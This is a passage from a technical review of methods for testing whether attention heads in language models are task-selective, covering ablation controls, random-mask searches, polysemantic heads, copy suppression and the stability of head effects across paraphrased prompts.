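The most serious doubt concerns the arithmetic heads in Qwen. On the original 25 prompts, removing the group lowered the maths score by 0.364 and the worst control's score by only 0.051. Quirke then tried 120 arithmetic prompts and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong. The ablation did this to 11 of them (9.2%), but also to 10.0% in the worst-hit control, mostly clock-time questions. Because Quirke changed both the number of prompts and the score, it is unclear which change removed the selectivity. Llama's digit heads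 passed a similar check, with 7.5% of answers changing from right to wrong in the target family and 2.5% in the worst control.

Chance may partly explain the Qwen result. A screen that picks the best few heads out of many hundreds will tend to pick heads whose margins were too high by chance on those 25 prompts. Measuring the margin again on new prompts corrects for this, and it takes little compute because only the selected heads need testing.

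### Searching with random masks

Testing heads one at a time is slow in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and choosing the five most damaging by removing each in turn, keeping the worst and starting again takes about 5,120 evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* cuts this to between 100 and 400 by applying random masks and working out afterwards which heads were responsible for the damage. Its researchers record the model's accuracy under each mask and solve

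x̂ = argmin_x (1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of masks, yᵢ is the accuracy under mask i, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i removes head j and 0 otherwise. The constant β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy attributed to head j. The last term, whose strength λ the researcher chooses, pushes most of the x's to zero, in line with the assumption that only a few heads matter for a given task.

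One search for maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B used 100 masks that each removed about 20 heads, so each head was missing from about two masks. A regression then estimated each head's effect on accuracy. A head gets a large negative estimate if accuracy falls sharply under both masks that remove it, and removing the other heads in those masks does little harm elsewhere. The method assumes that the effects of heads add up and treats any interaction as noise, an assumption violated by backup heads, which compensate when other heads are removed.

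The researchers looked for heads behind four abilities (mathematical reasoning, writing code, swearing and rhyming) in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed the top five heads for each ability and compared the damage to that ability with the average change on four general benchmarks, HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell by 23 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model, while the general average fell by at most 1.3 points. On the coding benchmark MBPP, the drop was 7 to 49 points, and the general average fell by up to 3.7.

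They infer that larger models localise abilities more strongly. The three Llama models fit this reasonably well, but the Qwen models do not. The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 23 points on GSM8K, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 61.

To check whether GSM8K is simply fragile, five random heads were removed from Llama 3.1 8B. This lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and the score on each of the other seven benchmarks by less than 3 points. GSM8K does seem easier to disturb, perhaps because the model has to write out several steps of reasoning without a mistake, but removing the five selected heads lowered the score by far more, 41 points. Mean ablation of the selected heads gave a similar drop of 36 points, so the result does not depend on setting the heads to zero.

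The researchers ran the search separately on GSM8K and on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, to test whether the heads are specialised for mathematics or only for one dataset. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Search run on | Change on GSM8K | Change on Arithmetic | Average change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
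| Arithmetic | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |

The two searches agreed on only two of their top five heads, but removing either set did nearly the same damage on each dataset. This is possible because very few heads account for most of the effect. Removing two heads in the middle layers lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. Earlier work had identified both, one attending to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Removing five heads allows for errors in the search, so the remaining heads on each list matter less and vary more. With 100 masks, on average only a third of the top five heads matched those found by removing heads individually.

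This is good evidence that a few heads matter much more for maths than for general language tasks. It is weaker evidence about how common such selectivity is, because the researchers first excluded "universal" heads, which turned up in the searches for several abilities. Excluding them makes the remaining heads look more selective as a class. Averaging the four general benchmarks is also more lenient than Quirke's method of taking the worst control, since an 8-point drop on BoolQ with no change on the other three would average to a 2-point drop.

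### Scores based on attention and output size

Some selectivity scores don't require removing any heads. One is Xu's ratio of a head's attention to an even spread:

attention ratio(h) = (attention to the target tokens) / (1 / (T − k))

T is the number of tokens in the sequence and k is the number of target tokens. Xu computes the ratio for six patterns, including attention to the previous token, to the first token, and to the token an induction head should pick. Xu assigns a head to the pattern with its highest ratio if that ratio is at least 30. For an induction experiment, Xu selects heads with a ratio of at least 50, but requires at least 100 for previous-token heads because their ratios run much higher.

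Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens, which makes these thresholds less demanding than they look. With one target token, a ratio of 30 means that the head gives it about 12% of its attention, and a ratio of 50 means about 20%, so a head can pass while sending 80% of its attention elsewhere. The same share of attention also gives a higher ratio in a longer sequence. In a clock-time question of 20 tokens, a head that gave all its attention to one correct token would score 19 and fail.

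Some of Xu's reported ratios cannot come from this formula, which has a maximum of T − k, or 255 for these sequences. One previous-token head has a ratio of 27,776. Xu presumably divided by the average attention that the head actually gave to the other tokens, as in one of Xu's experiments on a smaller model. The two versions are similar near the thresholds, where a ratio of 50 means about 20% of the head's attention under the formula and 16% under the measured version. At very high ratios, the measured version mostly reflects how close the stray attention is to zero, so a ratio of 27,776 does not mean a head is a hundred times more specialised than one at 277.

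Xu chose the threshold of 50 on a model with 410 million parameters, where removing every head above it reduced accuracy on repeated sequences to zero. In three models with about a billion active parameters, heads above 50 accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect. But these models predicted the repeated token correctly only 1% to 5% of the time before any heads were removed, so they had little accuracy to lose.

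Xu uses the attention ratio only to find candidate heads, then removes them to check their effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, three induction heads and three previous-token heads ranked highest on a separate measure of activity. Removing one induction head lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 5 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 16.1%, while removing one previous-token head lowered it by at most 1 point.

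Removing all six heads reduced accuracy to 0.85%. Removing six random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%, so removing almost any six heads there would have done about a third of the damage. Xu describes the selected heads' effect as about four times that of the random heads, but the figures give 2.8. Unlike a comparison with control families, a comparison with random heads shows only whether the selected heads matter more than their neighbours on one task, so a broadly important head would easily pass it.

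*CASS* measures how strongly a head responds to a task, without looking at where it attends. For each head and task, it averages the size of the vector the head adds to the residual stream. Call this average A(h, t), and let μ(h) be its mean across all the tasks. The task-selectivity score is then

S(h, t) = (A(h, t) − μ(h)) / (μ(h) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head with outputs of size 8 on coding and 2 on each of three other tasks has a mean of 3.5, so it scores about 1.29 for coding. Comparing coding with the other three tasks alone would give a ratio of 4. The score is lower because μ includes the target task, and with four tasks it cannot exceed 3 even for a head that is silent on the other three. The scores of one head also add up to zero across tasks, apart from the effect of ε, so almost every head has a positive score for something.

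In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-scoring fifth of heads for each of four tasks (coding, instruction following, maths and safety) overlapped little between most pairs of tasks. Coding and maths shared more heads than most pairs, possibly because they rely on some of the same processing. Their heads were concentrated in later layers, while the safety heads appeared more often in earlier ones.

These patterns of activity do not show that removing the heads would damage those tasks, because a head could write a large vector that later layers do not use. The size is also a total over all the tokens in a prompt, so longer prompts give larger values. If the coding prompts were longer than the safety prompts, many heads would look more selective for coding than they are. The score is still useful for narrowing down which heads to ablate, since it takes little compute and needs no correct answers.

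### Selectivity and importance

A head can be essential to a task without being selective for it. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes context-sensitive heads from task-critical ones. A context-sensitive head, such as an induction head, changes its attention pattern when a particular arrangement of tokens appears. A task-critical head is one the model needs to do the task. Many task-critical heads are context-sensitive, but not all. A previous-token head attends one token back whatever the text contains, yet other heads may depend on the information it moves.

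This distinction matters for methods that find important heads by comparing activations on different prompts. Andersen and colleagues adapted a pruning method that scores a head by its weights and activations. Their contrastive version replaces the activations with the difference between activations on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, so a head that behaves the same way on both scores close to zero.

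Andersen and colleagues compared the results with circuits found by path patching, a form of activation patching that traces effects along particular routes between components. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the path-patching circuit has 21 heads. The contrastive method selected 22 heads, 16 of them in that circuit, and these 22 restored 67% of the model's normal preference for the correct name. The researchers then added heads selected by the ordinary version of the pruning method, which does not subtract the corrupted activations. The combined set of 54 heads included 19 of the 21 and restored 93%. Its larger size may explain part of the improvement, but the researchers also found that some circuits depend on heads that behave alike on every input, which the contrastive method discards.

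Comparing task families has the same limitation. A head that does the same job in every family will have a margin near zero, however important it is to the model. In Mistral, removing the first-layer head with a margin of 0.001 does 22 times as much damage to maths as removing the group's top-ranked head, where the damage is only 0.039. Keeping only heads with large margins would therefore discard the head whose removal hurts arithmetic most.

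Universal heads are an extreme case. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by an average of 81 points on the two maths benchmarks, 63 points on two coding benchmarks and 38 points on the four general ones. Without this head, the model often repeated a sentence from its own reasoning on GSM8K, and on one coding benchmark it answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime. The head matters more for maths than the five selected maths heads do together, but it isn't a maths head, because removing it also damages performance on coding and general tasks.

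In Xu's model, removing any one of three previous-token heads made almost no difference to induction, possibly because other heads did the same work. Whether a head is critical depends on what else the model contains, so researchers have to measure its importance separately from its selectivity.

The previous-token head also shows that a head can be narrow in one sense and broad in another, because it performs a single simple operation that is useful for many kinds of text. There is strong evidence that it specialises in copying information from the previous token, but a test with other kinds of text would probably refute the claim that it specialises in names. The choice of families therefore has to match the claim being tested.

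### How near should the controls be?

A head can easily appear selective when the control task is very different from the target task. If removing a head hurts arithmetic but not questions about capital cities, the head does not support the model's general ability to answer questions. It could still respond to digits, a question format or short numerical answers. Controls that share these features with arithmetic but require a different computation can separate these explanations from a role in arithmetic itself.

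A control task can also be too similar to the target task. Removing the five heads found on GSM8K lowered scores by 40.6 points on GSM8K and 60.2 on Arithmetic. With Arithmetic as the control, the margin would be −19.6 and the heads would look unselective. But GSM8K problems require arithmetic, so removing heads that handle calculations should lower both scores. The same problem may apply to Qwen's maths heads in Quirke's test, where the worst-hit control was clock times, which also involve adding and subtracting. That result is evidence against the claim that the heads handle only plain sums, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they help with addition in general.

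A task family close to the target can serve as a control or as a second example of the target, and the researcher should decide which before looking at the results. If the claim is that the head helps with addition, word problems and clock times that involve addition belong in the target family, and the head should affect them too. If the claim is that the head helps only with written sums, they are controls.

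Selectivity tests also need a control for task format. The compressed-sensing researchers also searched for heads behind WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing a single head reduced WMDP accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC Challenge barely changed, so with only those three as controls, the head would appear to specialise in hazardous knowledge. But accuracy also fell to about 25% on MMLU, which tests ordinary knowledge in a very similar format. The researchers conclude that the head probably supports multiple-choice knowledge questions, whatever the subject.

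MMLU would be a poor choice as the only control, however. Removing another universal head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 77.2 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MMLU, so on that comparison the head would look like one of the most selective maths heads in the model. Removing it also lowered accuracy by 47.8 points on HellaSwag, 32.8 on ARC Challenge and 22.3 on BoolQ, so the head could pass or fail a selectivity test depending on which benchmark the researcher picked as the control.

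The model must also score well enough above chance on the control tasks for damage to show. Llama 3.2 1B scores 38% on ARC Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%, so ablating even a head that the model relies on completely can hardly lower its score by more than 13 points. One solution is to divide each drop by the difference between the model's normal accuracy and chance. By this measure, ablating the five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B removes about 52% of the above-chance accuracy on GSM8K and about 2.5% on the general benchmarks, taking chance as 50% on BoolQ and 25% on the other three. The contrast is still large here, but the correction can change the result when the raw differences are smaller.

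Quirke paired prompts that have the same answer but need different operations, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9, to check whether information readable from a head's output concerned the computation or only the wording. Such pairs could also serve as closer controls in an ablation test. Ablating a head that simply raises the score of "9" would affect both prompts, while ablating a head involved in addition should affect only the addition prompt.

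Useful controls would include at least one family with the same answer format as the target, one with similar content but a different computation, and one with little in common with it. Researchers should report the effect in every family alongside the margin or ratio, because a single number doesn't show which control failed. In Llama's date result, for example, the largest control damage of 0.721 would mean something different if it came from clock times, which share the idea of before and after, than if it came from capital cities.

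## Does a head that looks selective on a few tasks stay selective on ordinary text?

A selectivity score compares the target family only with the control families a researcher chose. A head could score well against six controls and still have most of its effect on text that resembles none of them. To check, researchers run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, such as web pages and code, and look at the places where the head is most active or where removing it changes the prediction.

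Checking heads on ordinary text is necessary because researchers usually pick a task, find the heads whose ablation hurts performance on it, and name the heads after the task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice, partly because a single head often does several things. Similarly, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, warn that their diagrams label each head by its role on the prompt under study, and that they don't generally expect it to play only that role on broader text.

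Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to re-examine two heads that earlier Anthropic studies had named in this way. Both names proved too narrow, but for different reasons.

### A head with three unrelated jobs

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters in each line. One early-layer head attends from each line break to the previous one, which allows it to compute the line's width.

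On ordinary text, this head also does two things unrelated to line breaks. In years from 1000 to 1999, it attends from the last three digits back to the "1", which is a separate token. In long words that the tokenizer has split, it often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Together with the line-break behaviour, these account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined.

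Tokens that look different to a person can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers took the token pairs that gave the largest head outputs and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. This supports the claim that the head does three jobs but doesn't prove it, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention. A stronger test would replace the head with three new heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

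Even the description of the year behaviour was slightly wrong. The attention patterns and examples that the researchers analysed in detail all fitted a rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when they kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off. A control family of questions could therefore reveal this behaviour if the questions were about the 1800s but miss it entirely if they were about the 1990s.

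Researchers call a head with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and later layers can distinguish them from that output alone. Ablating the whole head removes all of its jobs at once, so an E measured on line breaks does not reveal the head's work on years or split words.

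### A head with one general job

The other head came from Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions. One of their prompts asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A fairly small group of heads attended from the end of the prompt to the option the model had marked as correct, and copied its letter to the output. The researchers traced this to features, directions in the model's internal state that match recognisable properties of the text. One feature marked the correct answer, and moving it to a different option changed the model's choice.

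When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. It was also active when the model labelled the sentiment of a sentence, and in a dialogue between two speakers. PCA showed a continuous cloud with no clusters. In every example they examined, the head copied content from the token it attended to. The keys marked the content as relevant, and the queries indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind.

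The features differed in each setting, so the head might still have had many jobs that only looked alike. To test this, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the weights that produce the head's keys and checked which other features were close to it. The nearest ones marked relevant content in other settings. These features are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together. For the line-width head, the same analysis of a year feature found only other features about years.

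Their best guess is that the head's only job is to help the model repeat earlier context by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against every example in the dataset.

Some translation heads in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* serve several relations between words and may be similar. Modifying one of these "general-purpose" heads can improve several kinds of translation, and the paper infers that the updates they write share some component. That would make the heads general rather than polysemantic, but the evidence is indirect, because several separate mechanisms in one head could also improve scores on several tasks.

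This distinction affects how common polysemantic heads appear to be. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that 90% of heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, based on the ten features most closely tied to each head. Some of these heads may have one general job, because features that look unrelated can play the same part in a head's computation, as they do in the answer-selection head. The method can also miss polysemantic heads, because it doesn't detect jobs whose features fall outside the top ten.

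### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression*, an earlier study by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, did have a precise description to test. It examined one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers and found that the head's role goes well beyond IOI. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

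They tested this on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit, and 80% of the sample met three conditions:

- the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text;
- the head attended to that token;
- the head lowered that token's score.

They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. If D_partial is the change after this partial deletion and D_full is the change after mean ablation of the whole head, then

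effect explained = 1 − D_partial / D_full

The result was 76.9%. The description worked best in the 1% of cases where the head had the largest effects, reaching 88.1%. It doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

A selectivity test that uses the sign of E would give misleading results for this head, because the same behaviour would look harmful in one family and helpful in another. E is negative in IOI, where the head suppresses the correct answer, and positive in the "love" example, where it suppresses a wrong token. McDougall and colleagues also tested heads on repeated random tokens, where this head again pushed against the repetition more than any other head in the model. They concluded that a component can appear to follow a task-specific algorithm when it is following a more general pattern.

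### How the two kinds score on selectivity

The figures in this table are invented, because Luger and colleagues studied attention and activations and did not report ablation effects for either head. The figures show how the line-width head and the answer-selection head could get the same margins.

| | Line-width head | Answer-selection head |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the target family | 1.0 (line breaks) | 1.0 (multiple choice) |
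| Largest effect in arithmetic and capital-city controls | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect in one added control | 0.7 (dates in the 1800s) | 0.7 (sentiment labels) |
| New margin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding the right control makes both heads look much less selective. To tell them apart, the researcher has to redefine the target family. For the answer-selection head, a broader description such as "copies content that the model has marked as relevant" covers both multiple choice and sentiment labels. With both tasks in the target family, the average effect there is 0.85, and the margin against the original controls recovers to 0.75. The head is specialised, but in a more general operation than answer selection.

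The line-width head has no such description. "Links a token to an earlier one that belongs with it" would cover split years, split words and perhaps line breaks, but it would also predict strong attention in many places where the head may do nothing, such as from a surname to a first name. A broad description therefore has to predict where the head will be inactive as well as where it will be active. Otherwise, a researcher could call any head selective by making its description vague enough.

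### Heads that fit neither description

Some heads have a main job and several smaller ones. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that move one step along an ordered list, for example by raising the score of "Tuesday" after reading "Monday". To count as a successor head, a head had to do this for more than half the tokens in eight lists, including numbers, months and letters. The researchers measured the effect of the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection.

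Succession accounted for 38.2% of this head's reduction of the model's prediction loss, and another 28.7% fitted none of the paper's categories. The remaining third came from three other behaviours. The head predicted acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", skipped ahead in lists, such as from "first" to "third", and copied earlier tokens. Skipping ahead is close to succession, but forming acronyms is not. A selectivity test with all eight lists as targets and factual questions as the control might still make the head look specialised, because neither the lists nor the questions would require an acronym.

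The same-set suppression head, the last of the HeadVis cases, is harder to classify. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended mostly between places, people and teams, but in unexpected pairs. From "Madrid", for example, it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They then wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. From the country's name, the head attended to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance.

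The head's weights support this reading. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the head turns countries into queries and cities into keys, that average falls to −0.47, while the average for cities in other countries is about zero, so attention moves away from the country's own cities.

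On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some strong examples had no places in them, and others linked places from the same region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and its median was 0.27 when they used the other 51 African countries. So the mechanism operates on ordinary text, but the researchers think it is only part of what the head does with places. If the head had been tested only on the 185 sentences, its result would have been one of the clearest in the study.

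### Heads that matter only on rare text

Broad text can also make a specialised head look unimportant. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) measured the importance of every head in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from each of several kinds of text. It scored each head by how close its output was to the total in the residual stream after all the additions, without removing any heads.

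The heads that mattered most for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on C4, a general collection of web pages. Different heads stood out for code and for languages other than English. The researchers examined the heads' weights and found that some of the code heads also promoted programming words such as "Java" and "return". Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but several heads were active for only one of the two.

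These scores, like others computed without ablation, may not reflect a head's effect on the answer. The addition prompts also differ from web text in format, though this is less of a problem for the comparison between addition and subtraction.

Averaging over ordinary text will hide heads that specialise in rare tasks. Suppose a head has an effect of 2.0 when the model answers a sum, which happens once in 10,000 tokens, and no effect elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.0002. A head with an effect of 0.05 on every token would look 250 times as important, even though the model depends on the first head for sums. Average importance on ordinary text therefore can't replace the selectivity test.

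### What a broad-text check should include

The sample should resemble the model's training data, with separate samples of rarer material such as code, arithmetic and other languages. A small sample can miss a head's rare jobs. Gould and colleagues' 128 passages contain about 65,000 tokens, so a job that arises once in 100,000 tokens would probably not appear in them.

The researcher should then examine examples from across the head's whole range of activity, because the strongest examples alone can make a description seem more complete than it is, as the gap between 88.1% and 76.9% for copy suppression shows. The code that Luger and colleagues released with HeadVis sorts sequences into ten groups by how active the head is and takes examples from each. It also leaves out attention to and from the first token, which is where inactive heads usually attend.

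The next step is to write the head's job down as a rule that a program can apply, and to measure how much of the head's effect falls where the rule applies:

coverage = Σ |E(x)| over tokens x that fit the rule / Σ |E(x)| over all tokens

The formula uses absolute values so that helpful and harmful effects don't cancel out. If a head's absolute effects add up to 50 across the sample and 38 of that falls on tokens that fit the rule, coverage is 76%. A rule that applies to every token would score 100%, so the researcher also needs to check how often the rule applies and the head does nothing.

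*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tests a feature that predicts "board" when an earlier phrase is repeated. The researchers wrote a simple rule to identify such cases and found that strong activations of the feature almost always fitted it. They also searched for cases that fitted the rule but didn't activate the feature, and found 68 in a million tokens. In those cases "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because a different repeated phrase pointed more strongly to another word.

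Small edits to a prompt can reveal limits that a sample of text misses. Changing one year at a time showed the cut-off at 1986, and swapping one country for another linked a confusing example to a known mechanism. These edits take little compute, and the researcher can also measure E on each edited prompt.

A check on one head may still miss work that the head shares with others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into small components instead of starting from heads, and finds that components in attention layers usually span several heads. This was true even of attention to the previous token, which researchers often credit to single heads. Luger and colleagues suspected that some behaviours are hard to understand from any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together, but they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. Work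 spread over several heads is not by itself such a case. However, it does mean that low coverage for one head may occur because other heads share the work, so the researcher should repeat the measurement for the group.

Looking at heads on broad text has recently become much easier. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring language models' internals. The pages show where each head attends in a sample of public text, and a search function ranks heads by measures such as how strongly they behave like induction heads. The pages don't show the effect of removing a head. Their main use in testing selectivity is to suggest missing controls. If a head that seems to specialise in line breaks also attends between the parts of a year, the researcher can write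 a family of prompts about years, ablate the head on them, and recalculate the margin.

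## How is stability across paraphrases tested?

A head can pass the selectivity test and still depend on how the question is phrased, so the stability test compares E across different wordings of the same questions.

### Building a set of paraphrases

A paraphrase has to keep the computation and the answer the same, but it can change the prompt to different degrees. The smallest change replaces a few words, so that "What is 3:40 plus 35 minutes?" becomes "What time is 35 minutes after 3:40?". A larger change alters the template, for example by giving the starting time in one sentence and asking the question in the next. The largest change alters the format, for example by replacing the question with worked examples or offering multiple-choice options.

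A paraphrase changes too much if the model has to compute something else or begin its answer with a different token. "How many minutes past four is it, 35 minutes after 3:40?" needs the same sum, but the answer is now 15 rather than 4:15. Multiple choice is a borderline case because the model has to produce a letter, which brings in heads that copy letters. Researchers should report results for new formats separately from results for new wordings. They should also reword the corrupted prompt in the same way as the clean one and keep the same wrong answer in the logit difference. Otherwise the change in E will partly reflect a change in the measurement.

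Language models can write the paraphrases. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 405B worked examples of a task and asked it for ten instructions that would produce the same behaviour. They did this 20 times per task and removed duplicates. They then kept the five instructions that worked best with the model under study, and only the prompts that model answered correctly.

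This filter makes sense, since we can learn little from E about how a model does a task that it fails. But it can remove many ordinary wordings. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for antonyms of the same words in several ways, and its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four. A head that looks stable on the five best instructions may not be stable on the prompts people write, so researchers should report how many prompts the filter removed for each wording.

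### Measures of agreement

Three statistics describe a single head. Write Eₚ for its effect under wording p, Ē for the average over all wordings and s for their standard deviation:

sign agreement = share of wordings in which Eₚ has the same sign as Ē

relative spread = s / |Ē|

worst case = smallest Eₚ

The table applies them to four invented heads under five wordings.

| Head | Effects under five wordings | Average | Sign agreement | Relative spread | Worst case |
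|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.9, 0.4, 1.6, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, −1.0 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 1.12 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.01 | 3 of 5 | 1.87 | −0.01 |

Heads A, B and C have the same average effect, but only A is stable. B always helps, but how much depends on the wording. C helps in four wordings and hurts in the fifth. The fifth result might reflect a real limit on what the head does or a badly written paraphrase, so the researcher should check that wording before drawing a conclusion. A head's worst-case effect also tends to fall as the researcher adds wordings, so it is comparable between heads only if they are all tested on the same wordings.

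Head D has the highest relative spread, but it is inactive rather than unstable. Relative spread, like the selectivity ratio, becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, so the researcher has to check the size of |Ē| first. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a similar problem in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* when they scored circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. Their score divides a circuit's error by the size of the behaviour the circuit should reproduce. One sentence scored about 20 while most others from the same template scored low, and the extreme values came mainly from sentences on which the model barely showed the behaviour.

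Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two wordings rank all the heads, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a model with a thousand heads, most of them inactive for the task, the order of the inactive heads is mostly noise, so the correlation can be low even when both wordings agree perfectly on the ten heads that matter.

The Jaccard index avoids this by comparing only the top k heads for each wording:

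J = (heads in both lists) / (heads in either list)

If two top-ten lists share eight heads, the Jaccard index J is 8/12, or 0.67, and if they share nine, it is 9/11, or 0.82. The index is sensitive to the cutoff, because noise alone can swap the tenth and eleventh heads when their effects are as close as 0.101 and 0.100. A low index doesn't mean that every head is unstable, so for a claim about one head, it is more useful to report the share of wordings in which that head ranks in the top k.

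### Separating wording from other sources of variation

E also varies between prompts with the same wording, so a researcher must find out how much of the variation comes from rewording. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) give the most detailed evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, where they measured the effects of edges (connections between one component and a later one) rather than of whole heads.

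One study first patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each input, for indirect object identification (IOI) and for a task in which the model has to name a year later than the one given. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. The study then used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A researcher who ranks heads by a gradient estimate could therefore mistake approximation error for sensitivity to wording. Exact ablation avoids this error and is practical for a few dozen candidate heads.

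Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of a relative spread of 0.5 between single inputs. The standard error is 0.5/√25, or 10% of the mean, over 25 independent prompts, and 5% over 100. The larger problem arises when researchers use a cutoff on these averages to select edges or heads, because small errors near the cutoff determine which ones are included.

Méloux and colleagues measured this by repeatedly searching for circuits on altered data. They altered the data by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement), by generating new prompts of the same kind, and by paraphrasing. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of edges.

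| Change to the data | Reported average | Average over the five model–task pairs that had all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fresh prompts | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second column is the fairer comparison. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the third task, subject–verb agreement, because its prompts were so simple. The task therefore counts towards only the first two averages. It raises both, partly because GPT-2 small's circuit for this task was a single edge, which matched perfectly every time.

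On these tasks, rewording the prompts changed the circuit no more than drawing new prompts did. This is reassuring about paraphrases but not about circuits in general, because resampling the same dataset replaced a large share of the edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model–task pairs they bootstrapped, only one reached this threshold, and its circuit had a single edge. They also point out that the index counts all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges change.

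For a single head, a researcher can separate wording from the other sources by testing every item in every wording. An item here is one underlying question, such as 3:40 plus 35 minutes. The effect for item i in wording p is then

Eᵢₚ = μ + aₚ + bᵢ + eᵢₚ

where μ is the overall average, aₚ is the shift due to the wording and bᵢ is the shift due to the item. The remainder eᵢₚ covers measurement noise and any tendency of particular items to react to particular wordings. Because each wording contains the same items, the bᵢ cancel when the researcher compares wordings. With n items, the variance due to wording is approximately

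variance due to wording = (variance of the wording averages) − (variance of e) / n

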